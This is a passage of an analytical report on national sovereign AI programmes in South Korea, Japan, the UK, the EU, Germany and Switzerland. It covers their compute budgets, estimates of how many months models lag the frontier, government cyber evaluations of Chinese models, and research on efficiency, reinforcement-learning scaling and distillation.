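| Cloud purchase, June 2026 | 2.08 trillion won | 2,016 Rubin and 7,688 B300 | 214 million won |
| National AI Computing Center | 2.5 trillion won | 15,000 of various types | 167 million won |

The frontier project looks expensive in this table largely because Rubin is a much faster chip. The ministry counted the June purchase as equal to about 19,000 of Nvidia's older B200s, which works out to 109 million won per B200. *정부, 초당 '3경 5000조번 연산' 베라루빈 등 최신 GPU 1만장 공급* (최, 2026) gives Rubin's speed as 3.5 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. This is almost certainly its peak in 4-bit arithmetic, about 3.5 times that of a B200. By that measure, the frontier project's chips equal about 35,000 B200s, and the price is again about 109 million won per B200.

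The budget is therefore in line with what the ministry last paid for chips installed and ready to use. The banks' estimates cover only the racks, so a government that multiplies a bank's estimate per rack by the number of racks it wants could budget about half the money it needs.

The data budget is also generous. 서 reports that the 800 billion won is for about a trillion tokens of high-quality data, or roughly $600 per million tokens. Ordinary web text costs almost nothing by comparison, so at this price the ministry should be getting licensed or expert-written material.

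The state is spending 25 billion won ($19 million) on talent, enough to pay about 77 people for a year at MiniMax's average pay. It is spending over 150 times as much on the chips that these people will have to run efficiently. The companies will presumably pay most salaries from their own share of the money.

### What the Korean chips could train

The duration formula uses Rubin's peak speed, which depends heavily on the number format. Nvidia specifies about 1.75 × 10¹⁶ operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic but only 4 × 10¹⁵ in 16-bit. SK Telecom trained A.X K1 in 8-bit, and the company's figures imply that each chip sustained only 10–16% of its peak speed in that format, so 40% would be a large improvement.

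| Format and utilisation | Time for 10²⁷ FLOP | Compute possible in 8.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, 40% | 5 months | 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 8-bit, 15% | 14 months | 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 16-bit, 40% | 24 months | 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

The table assumes that all 10,080 chips work on one run. The 8.6 months are the longest run worth doing.

Minister Bae has repeatedly said that a model on the scale of Mythos needs about 10,000 Rubin chips. If Greenblatt's guess of 10²⁷ FLOP for Mythos is right, that number is reasonable, provided Korean engineers use each chip much more efficiently than SK Telecom did for A.X K1. At SK Telecom's efficiency, the run would take over a year, which is too long to be worth finishing.

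His number also leaves no chips for experiments. In the best case, all 10,080 chips could do 2.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. If the Korean project used the same share of its computing for final runs as MiniMax did, those runs would get about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the scale of Grok 4. Private investors could double the number of chips, though some of their money will have to go on staff and electricity.

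The Rubin chips that the ministry ordered in June should enter service in the first half of 2027, and those for the frontier project will probably follow later in the year, if Nvidia can supply them. A long final run might then begin in early 2028. If leading runs kept growing fivefold a year, they would by then be about sixteen times as large as the best case in the table, and Korea's model would match the scale of leading runs in early 2026. That could still meet Ryu's target, depending on how far the Chinese developers have advanced by then.

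### Noetra and Lumen Sovereign

Japan has announced a larger sum than South Korea, reportedly around $6 billion, for a domestic model that a consortium called Noetra will develop, according to CNA's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026). The government announced the model in July 2026 alongside a plan for 10 million AI-equipped robots in more than a dozen sectors by 2040. Noetra's model may therefore have to support industrial robots as well as compete with chatbots and coding agents.

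If Japan's total spending is 7 to 20 times the cost of its final runs, as in the company accounts, $6 billion would support final runs worth $300–860 million. At the prices in the worked example, that much would buy 2–6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, again about the scale of Grok 4. The estimate assumes Japan spends all the money on one generation of models. If it spreads the money over several years, each model will get less while the leaders' runs keep growing.

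Britain's Lumen Sovereign has a much weaker financial basis. Cosine, a start-up barely three years old, presented it in June 2026 as the country's first sovereign frontier model. *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that BT, HSBC, BAE Systems and other large companies have agreed to help design it. The companies signed memoranda of understanding, which are usually not binding and are much weaker commitments than orders. On the same occasion, the prime minister, Keir Starmer, pledged £400 million for sovereign computing, but this was not a grant to Cosine.

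Cosine plans to train the model on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips that are about as fast as H100s. Even if Cosine had the entire machine for 8.6 months, it could do only about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation, a twentieth of the compute in the worked example. The companies that signed may get a useful model for confidential work, but it is unlikely to be a frontier model.

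### Two European competitions

The European Commission launched its Frontier AI Grand Challenge on February 13, 2026. According to the Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026), one winning project will get up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for a year to train an open model with the equivalent of at least 400 billion parameters. The model should outperform the best existing systems on "a range of relevant tasks". Applications closed on April 13 (EuroHPC JU, 2026).

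The challenge is part of the Commission's Apply AI Strategy, which also includes a broader Frontier AI Initiative to bring together European companies and researchers working on advanced models.

The winner would get about 1,000 of EuroHPC's roughly 40,000 H100-equivalents, which could do 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation. This is about six times the compute needed for A.X K1, but an eightieth of that in the worked example. The winner would also have to run its experiments within that allowance unless it had other chips.

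The minimum size is therefore a poor guide to how capable the model will be. If all 400 billion parameters were active, the winner could train on only about 5 trillion tokens, half as many as A.X K1. The Commission recommends a mixture of experts, which avoids this problem. A team could then meet the size requirement with compute to spare, but its training run would still be far below frontier scale. The model might outperform the leading models on selected tasks, such as work in smaller European languages.

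The Next Frontier AI Challenge, run by Germany's Federal Agency for Breakthrough Innovation (SPRIND), has €125 million (about $146 million) for new companies that develop their own models. According to SPRIND's *LEAPFROGGING OUR WAY TO EUROPEAN SOVEREIGNTY IN AI* (2025), the agency hopes to find new types of model and more efficient ways to train them, rather than join the current race in language models.

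The plan was to support ten teams for 24 months from July 2026 with computing, technical help and advice on building a company. Up to three winners would go forward in autumn 2028, ready to raise €1 billion each from investors. If SPRIND divided the money equally, each team would get €12.5 million. That would pay for about 10²⁵ FLOP if spent entirely on renting H100s at $2 an hour, enough to test new ideas at a respectable scale.

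A method that cut training costs tenfold would be worth far more to Europe than another model of A.X K1's size, so SPRIND's bet is sensible for its price. But it is a slow route to a national model, because the winners will still have to raise their €1 billion after the autumn of 2028. Even today, that would not cover the final run in the worked example. The best of them may also be tempted to sell to an American company, as Inflection AI's founders in effect did.

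### Apertus, a finished model

EPFL and ETH Zurich, two Swiss technical universities, released Apertus in September 2025, about 21 months after starting their joint AI initiative. They trained the model from scratch with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The larger version has 70 billion parameters, all of them active, and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. That works out to 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, three times as much as for A.X K1.

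At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, the run would take about 4.4 million H100-hours, which would cost $9–13 million to rent at $2–3 an hour. The universities could use Alps, an existing public supercomputer, so they did not have to rent chips or wait for chips and electricity.

Apertus performs below the frontier. The canton of Ticino nevertheless adapted it to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model did this better than Meta's Llama Scout, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). The comparison covers only one task and one competitor, and Scout was never the best American model. Still, it shows that a public body can get good results on a narrow task from a model it can inspect and run itself.

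| Programme | Dates | Public money | Chips | Result | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, competition | June 2025 to February 2027 | about $350 million; about $150 million spent by September 2026 | about 3,000 H100-equivalents rented for round one | several open models | three teams left |
| South Korea, frontier project | from March 2027 | $3.5 billion in the 2027 budget | 10,080 Rubins planned | none yet | budget passed |
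| Japan, Noetra | announced July 2026 | around $6 billion, reported | no public figure cited | none yet | planned |
| UK, Lumen Sovereign | announced June 2026 | no direct grant cited | Isambard-AI | none yet | memoranda signed |
| EU, Grand Challenge | call from February to April 2026 | computing time | up to 2.5% of EuroHPC capacity for a year | none yet | applications closed |
| Germany, SPRIND challenge | July 2026 to autumn 2028 | €125 million | rented as needed | none yet | two-year funding phase |
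| Switzerland, Apertus | December 2023 to September 2025 | computing time and university staff | Alps | open model with 70 billion parameters | in use |

### Announced and spent money

CNAS tracks government-backed projects in computing, models and data. Its index had one project in January 2023 and 184 in 67 countries by mid-2026, including 41 that began in the first half of that year. Most of them will not lead to a national model. About 59% of the projects are for infrastructure such as data centres, 32% are for models and 9% are for data. Among the newest projects, 80% are for infrastructure.

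Many of the roughly 63 model projects adapt a model that someone else built. Of the 25 that name their base model, 14 used Meta's Llama. In June 2026, 21 governments or institutions were training models from scratch, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024. CNAS finds that all of these models lag far behind the frontier, and about two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters. Apertus and A.X K1 are therefore among the larger ones.

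Investment is even more concentrated than the projects. Ten countries account for about 90% of disclosed investment, and the UAE and Japan alone account for nearly two-thirds. Outside the top ten, a country's total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars. This is enough for a usable national model but, based on the ratios in the company accounts, far too little for a frontier programme.

CNAS warns that these totals also combine announced plans, signed contracts, approved budgets and money already spent, because the underlying documents often don't distinguish between them. Japan's $6 billion for Noetra and the roughly $150 million that South Korea has put into its competition are both "investment" in this sense, although only the Korean money has produced any models.

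South Korea's frontier project is further along than most because parliament has approved its public funding. But the government has not yet chosen a recipient, and the private half of the funding depends on investors who have not publicly committed. The EU's gigafactories are at an earlier stage, since most of their target funding was still uncommitted when the call opened.

Even when the money is spent, programmes often deliver less independence than their announcements promise. More than three-fifths of the projects in the index name a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. Nvidia supplies chips to 45% of the infrastructure projects. South Korea has some protection because Samsung and SK Hynix make much of the memory that Nvidia needs, but few other countries on the list have anything comparable to offer.

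## Benchmark comparisons between models of similar training scale

No national programme has yet trained a model at frontier scale, so companies give better evidence of how close such a model would come to the leaders. xAI has reached frontier training scale, and Chinese developers are only months behind the leaders despite using far less computing power.

### From scores to months

To compare models that took different tests, analysts put them all on one scale. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) borrows a method from school exams, item response theory. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as questions, and assumes that a model of capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

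p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

A program then finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI converts the capabilities into points, so that 400 more points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. CAISI (2026) gave 800 points to the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and 1,260 to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. By that measure, GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek's model solves half the time.

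Epoch AI's Capabilities Index also combines many benchmarks. On its scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

The lag is the time since the leaders moved past the follower's score. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on April 20, 2026, and it scores 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. The first American model to score higher was Gemini 3 Pro, with 153.5, on November 18, 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was five months behind at release. The lag then grows daily until a better Chinese model appears, which is why Epoch AI averages the daily lag over a period.

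Small differences in score can change the estimated lag a lot. Zhipu's GLM-5.1, released on April 7, 2026, scores 149.9, just under GPT-5. Taken literally, that puts it eight months behind. But when Epoch AI compares China with the United States, it treats scores within one point as equal. By that rule, GLM-5.1 matches the leading American models released before Gemini 3 Pro, and the lag falls to under five months.

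Epoch AI's comparison of open-weight and closed models has the same problem. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models, nearly all of them Chinese, were on average four months behind. This assumes a model has caught up once it might plausibly be as good, given the uncertainty in both scores. The lag is six months if its score has to be higher. Dividing the average gap of 8 points by the rate at which the best score has risen since late 2024, which Epoch AI puts at 14 points a year, gives a lag of about seven months.

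The leaders have improved faster since then. The best score has risen from 159 in late April to 173 now, according to *Grok 3*, Epoch AI's page on xAI's model. That is over 20 points a year. At this pace, a developer that stays seven months behind trails by about 13 points instead of 8.

### Estimates for China, Europe and Meta

Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) finds it about as capable as GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), compares cyber skills alone. It puts GLM-5.2 four months behind the frontier on short tasks and almost seven months behind on long simulated attacks. The institute measured gaps of six to ten months for most of 2025.

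| Source | Follower | Period | Skills | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models | 2023–2025 | general | 7 months (range 4–14) |
| Epoch AI | open-weight models | January–May 2026 | general | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | general | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | general | 6 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | cyber | 4–7 months |
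| RAND Europe | European companies | December 2025 | general | 6–12 months |

Later estimates for China range more widely. A Mozilla report in September put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware (*China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*). In November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could widen the gap to as much as nine months.

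The European range fits Epoch AI's scores for Mistral. By the same method as for Kimi K2.6, Mistral Large, released in February 2024, was more than 11 months behind GPT-4. The November 2024 version of Mistral Large 2 was five or six months behind, and Mistral Medium 3, from May 2025, was about eight months behind, though its score is so uncertain that the true lag could be anything from under five months to over a year. Mistral is an established company that has built several generations of models, so a new European project should expect to start further behind.

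American companies also fall behind. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was almost seven months behind in April 2025, but its Muse Spark was only two months behind a year later. A company with Meta's money can evidently recover from a bad generation of models, but few national projects could afford to.

The Chinese lag may be a poor guide for other countries. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) distinguishes what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, staff and data from what they get from the United States, for example through distillation or smuggled chips. A public project that followed American rules and terms of use would have to do without much of what Chinese developers get from the United States.

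How much a lag matters depends on the use. A translation service loses little by running on a six-month-old model. But *EU’s AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2*, a June 2026 commentary, argues that dismissing a lag of a few months is a dangerous mistake in cybersecurity, where even a brief lead can be decisive. It expected models as capable as Mythos to be widely available by the end of the year, leaving defenders little time to fix the flaws Mythos had found.

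### Public and private tests

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with models that were two months old. CAISI, which tested it partly on tasks that developers can't see in advance, put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. The difference is clearest when similar skills are tested in public and in private:

| Benchmark | Tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond, science questions | public | 90% | 96% |
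| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | public | 74% | 81% |
| PortBench, rewriting programs in another language | private | 44% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract puzzles | seen by few outsiders | 46% | 79% |

Two things probably contribute to the wider gap on private tests. One is that developers train for the public tests, either deliberately or because the questions and answers end up in their data. The other is that the private tests are harder, which leaves more room for a gap to appear. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it didn't pick them because DeepSeek did badly on them.

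GLM-5.2 had the same weakness. Zhipu ranked it between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding ability, but it scored 42% on PortBench, compared with 60% for the older Opus 4.6 and 80% for Mythos Preview.

News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which makes China look even closer. Stanford University's AI Index put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global (2026). *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 6% in June, down from 9% in May. By October the figure was around 3%, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

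These percentages compare scores and don't measure how far behind a model is in time. They also shrink as both models approach a perfect score. On GPQA-Diamond, DeepSeek V4 Pro is only six percentage points behind GPT-5.5 but makes two and a half times as many mistakes. A government that wants to know how far behind its model is should ask for the release date of the leading model that its own model matches on private tests.

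### The government assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on July 16, 2026, beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building web pages in tests by the evaluator Arena, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), scaling01 counted that, on the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, K3 outscored Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up.

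A week after the release, the British and American institutes published a joint assessment of the model's cyber skills that reached a very different result. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) used two tests. The first, ExploitBench, comes from Carnegie Mellon University and covers 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets a flawed version of the software and has to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns marks for each stage, from crashing the program to running any code on the target machine.

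Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 didn't reach the last stage on any of the 41 flaws, while the best American models reached it on an average of 20. Kimi K3 could therefore do part of the work of an attack but couldn't take over a machine.

The second test, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers in four sections. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Each model had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, and the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack once, and its other nine attempts averaged around 15 steps. GLM-5.2, released a month earlier, averaged 11.

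The assessment doesn't estimate the lag in months, but CAISI's earlier ExploitBench scores give a rough minimum. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, both from April, had scored 41% and 57%. Kimi K3 still scored below both in July, so it was at least about three months behind in this skill. GLM-5.2's score differed by almost three points between the two evaluations, too little to change that conclusion.

The institutes call their results preliminary. They ran only some of their usual tests because of the way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, and the model's overall cyber rating is based on ExploitBench alone. They also tested the American models without their outer safeguards. The simulated network had no defenders and contained a deliberate way in, so breaking into it doesn't prove that a model could break into a well-protected company.

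Even so, the assessment is better evidence of whether the models are equally capable than a ranking of web pages. Long attacks require a model to plan, detect its mistakes and keep going for hours, and few public benchmarks test that. Distillation may partly explain the gap in these skills, as The Decoder suggests.

Moonshot may have trained Kimi K3 below frontier scale despite the model's size, because only 104 billion of its parameters are active. If Moonshot used 30 trillion tokens, twice as many as DeepSeek-V3 was trained on, pre-training took about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about a fiftieth of the 10²⁷ FLOP run in the worked example. Reaching 10²⁷ FLOP would have required training Kimi K3 on about 1,600 trillion tokens.

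### Large runs that did not take the lead

The best test of what scale alone achieves is a model with at least as much training compute as its rivals. Epoch AI has both compute estimates and scores for several such models:

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Confidence in compute | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | confident | 129.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | confident | 133.1 |
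| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | likely | 139.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | likely | 142.0 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | likely | 137.7 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | speculative | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | speculative | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | likely | 148.2 |

Grok 3 is the clearest case in which compute alone did not determine the benchmark result. xAI used about ten times as much compute for it as Anthropic did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out a week later and scored almost three points higher. The uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap, so Grok 3 may have been just as good, but the extra compute did not put it well ahead. Grok 3 mini, a smaller xAI model that reasons before it answers, also scored two points higher than Grok 3.

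Grok 3 was only a few months behind OpenAI's o1, which had passed its level in December 2024, two months before xAI presented Grok 3 and almost four months before developers could use it through xAI's API. At that point, Grok 3 ranked sixth of the 102 models that Epoch AI tracked, a remarkable result for a two-year-old company. Matching it would be a good achievement for a new national project with the same compute, because xAI also had experienced researchers and billions of dollars.

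GPT-4.5 was trained with slightly more compute than Grok 3 but scored lower. OpenAI was then the most experienced developer in the field, so inexperience can't explain the lower score. GPT-4.5 lacked the extensive reasoning training that o1 had received, and o1 scored five points higher.

xAI did reach parity with Grok 4, but only briefly. In July 2025 its score was practically the same as that of OpenAI's o3, the best-known leader at the time. Four weeks later GPT-5 overtook it with about an eighth of the compute. By January 2026 Kimi K2.5 had also passed it, with little more than a hundredth. A country that spends years preparing one very large run could lose its advantage just as quickly.

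Llama 3.1-405B came closer to justifying its training compute. It was trained with about 40% more compute than Epoch AI estimates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month earlier, and scored only one point lower. Five months later, though, DeepSeek-V3 scored four points higher than Llama with less than a tenth of the compute. Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth in April 2025 but then delayed its release, so there are no independent scores to compare.

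### Uncertain compute and hidden models

The compute estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more, especially the two that Epoch AI calls speculative. An error of that size wouldn't remove the tenfold difference between Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Epoch AI also bases some of its estimates on benchmark scores, but that would tend to hide cases like Grok 3, since a model with a middling score would get a middling compute estimate.

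A larger problem is that the estimates cover only the final run. Epoch AI thinks that, counting experiments, OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5's final run was smaller. A country trying to match GPT-5 with the 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the table would also need the results of the experiments that made such an efficient run possible.

The frontier may also be further ahead than public comparisons show. Epoch AI points out that leading developers don't always release their best models, for safety or competitive reasons. Mythos Preview was available only to selected partners when it scored 57% on ExploitBench, while the best generally available model in CAISI's comparison scored 41%. Chinese developers may be holding models back too, so nobody outside the companies can say how much this changes the lag. It is safer for a national project to assume that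 the leaders are already training or testing successors to the model it aims to match.

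## Experiments on what turns computing into capability

xAI trained Grok 3 with about ten times the compute of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and got a slightly lower score. How much capability a developer gets from its chips depends on the model's design, the data, the post-training and the team's experience. Researchers have tested several of these separately, though usually on models far smaller than the leaders'.

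### Effective compute

Analysts treat the quality of a developer's methods as a multiplier on its chips:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency

If a method reaches the same result as a reference method with a quarter of the operations, its efficiency is 4. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier estimate that the compute needed for a given result halved every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a national team whose methods are sixteen months behind the leaders' has missed two halvings. Its efficiency is a quarter of theirs, so its 100,000 chips do the work of 25,000 at a leading company.

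*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) reports a regression in which ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, by about 2.2. At that rate, a model that would have scored 50% scores about 38% with a quarter of the effective compute.

The halving time is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of a tenfold efficiency gain each year when post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold.

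| Efficiency gain per year | Halving time | Value of a chip with 16-month-old methods |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 12 months | 40% |
| 2.8× | 8 months | 25% |
| 10× | 3.6 months | 5% |
| 50× | 2.1 months | 0.5% |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that three often-quoted estimates measure different things, although they all give a halving time of six to eight months. One of them, from *The Price of Progress* (2025), is based on the falling price of running open models, so it is weak evidence about the cost of training them.

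Mertens and colleagues compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They attribute 80–90% of the performance of the best models to training compute. Compute explains so much because the top model at the end of the period was trained with almost 5,000 times as much of it as the top model at the start, and no difference in methods was that large. This is compatible with Grok 3, because two developers at the same scale differ only in their methods, which vary a lot. Even after the researchers allowed for developer and release date, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. A country that reaches frontier training scale has therefore dealt with the largest cause of the performance gap, but it could still end up with a mediocre model.

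### Architecture and training recipe

Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models with up to 29 million parameters. They changed one component at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same error. Most changes improved efficiency less than twofold. Multiplying the separate gains gives a predicted 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM, the standard design before 2017, but all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold improvement. A team that multiplies the savings reported in research papers can therefore easily overestimate its own efficiency.

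The largest gain came from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. This gain grew with scale. Epoch AI interprets the results as showing that the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate this to a factor of 352 at the scale of 2023. A better balance between parameters and training tokens adds a factor of 3.7, and everything else they considered adds a factor of only 2.6. The exact numbers are not very reliable because the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude.

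This is mostly good news for a new team, which can read about the Transformer and the right balance of parameters and tokens in public papers, so neither explains why it would trail the leaders today. But an idea can look unimpressive in a small model and become important in a large one. A team without the chips for large experiments may discard such an idea or never find out that it works.

### Training data

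Better data seems to have helped more than better model design, at least in small models. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026), Patel and Han took a public model recipe and a public text dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained the combinations from scratch with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data improved results as much as using 12 times the compute, compared with 3.7 times for switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one.

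These gains don't multiply either. The yearly rate that Patel and Han measured for both changes together implies about a 15-fold gain over the six years, while multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold.

The 2019 collection contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The 2025 collection draws on a much larger part of the web, and its makers trained a program to predict which pages would improve a model. Anyone can download the 2025 collection, so a national project can start with most of this gain. The leading developers also have data that isn't publicly available. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's and Anthropic's data-related costs, including tasks for reinforcement learning, are in the billions of dollars.

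How well a dataset performs also depends on the test. The Pile, a varied collection that includes patents, program code and parliamentary debates, did worse than the older Reddit-based dataset, probably because the benchmarks consist mainly of English multiple-choice questions. Similarly, a national project that uses part of its compute to train on its own languages and laws may benefit its users while barely improving its score on international benchmarks.

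Patel and Han warn that careful text selection may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well as good text. Their largest run used a hundred-millionth of the computing in the 10²⁷ FLOP example, so the 12-fold gain may not apply at frontier scale.

### Reinforcement learning

Post-training is less predictable than pre-training because reinforcement learning can run into a ceiling. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied this in experiments that took more than 400,000 hours on Nvidia GB200 chips. At the rate Anthropic pays for the newer GB300, that would cost about $2 million. Most of the runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems. The share of problems solved, R, rose with compute, C, along an S-shaped curve:

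R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

Here R₀ is the share solved at the start and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

Training recipes had different performance ceilings, partly because of rounding errors. Some chips generate the model's attempts while others update the model. The two groups run different software, so they calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, and these differences disturb training. Calculating the model's last layer with more precise numbers raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%.

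An efficiency multiplier cannot describe the effect of a lower ceiling. A hypothetical model that starts at 20%, with B = 2 and a ceiling of 61%, reaches 52% when compute is 1.9 times C_mid. If its ceiling were 52%, it would approach that level but never reach it, however much compute a government bought.

Tests that use little compute can also make the wrong recipe look better. Small batches of problems gave better results early in training, but larger batches overtook them as compute grew. Some settings became unstable only after about 4,000 chip-hours. Once Khatri and colleagues had a stable recipe, they could predict the result of a 100,000 chip-hour run from its first half.

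Such forecasts are less reliable for some of the skills that matter most. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that predictions in mathematics stay accurate up to about twice the compute used to make them, but those for coding and planning vary more. A team building a coding agent therefore needs fairly large trial runs, and a newcomer is likely to have the fewest chips to spare for them.

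The rounding fix also shows how fast some knowledge spreads. MiniMax found and published it, and Khatri and colleagues, several of whom worked at Meta, tested it the same year. In their final recipe, the fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model but helped a larger one, so a team that tested it only on the small model might have left it out.

### Computing spent on the answer

Reasoning models use more computing for each question because they write out long workings before they answer. When Khatri and colleagues raised the limit on output length from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens, the model learned more slowly at first, but its performance levelled off at a higher point. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would have.

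Longer answers increase the computing a developer must pay for on every question. A hypothetical model with 100 billion active parameters that uses 32,000 tokens per answer would need 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations for each one, at two operations per parameter per token. That would take 64 seconds on an H100 at 10% utilisation. A million such answers a day would occupy about 740 H100s, compared with about 12 for answers of 500 tokens.

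Two models with the same benchmark score may differ greatly in cost. scaling01 judges that Kimi K3 still reasons less efficiently than the American models. A ministry that compares only scores could choose a model that it can't afford to offer to the public.

### Failed runs and AI assistants

Papers mostly describe what worked and give much less detail about the settings that ruined a run, which is often what a new team most needs to know. Even Patel and Han's small version of GPT-3, a model whose recipe had been public for years, became unstable on one of the datasets. Gundlach and colleagues struggled to train a Transformer with an older method that, according to other researchers, works almost as well with the right settings.

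Small runs like these cost little to repeat, but if the 10²⁷ FLOP run from the worked example failed a quarter of the way through, the developer would lose about $350 million. Companies rarely publish their failures, so nobody has measured how much knowing about them helps. But that knowledge is one reason to expect a leader's fifth frontier-scale run to go better than a newcomer's first.

The leaders can also use their best models to build the next ones, sometimes before anyone else has access. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview six weeks before the company's selected partners did. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI contributors to the coding tool Codex completed very demanding pieces of code on about 2% of working days in spring 2025 and 8% a year later. This suggests that AI is making them more productive. It doesn't show how much sooner a better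 model arrives, because writing code is only part of the work and experiments still have to wait for chips.

A follower can get some of this help too. Kimi K3, which anyone can download, was level with Claude Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes chips run efficiently, so a national team could use it for the engineering that raises utilisation. The leaders would still have stronger models in-house and far more chips to run them on. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026) described the resulting advantage as perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and as likely to grow within a few years.

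### How far distillation helps

Distillation is the fastest way to get some of a leading developer's capability without repeating its research. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, on the outputs of commercial GPT, Claude and Gemini models and tested it on two sets of maths problems.

| Training | School maths (GSM8K) | Competition maths (MATH) |
|---|---|---|
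| None | 1% | 1% |
| Questions and answers only | 3% | 11% |
| Full outputs of a stronger model | 52–55% | 12–16% |

Training on the stronger models' full reasoning helped the student model enormously on the easy problems but only a little on the hard ones. The student learned less from summaries of the reasoning than from the full text. A leading company can therefore make distillation less useful by hiding its model's reasoning, as OpenAI and Google have done.

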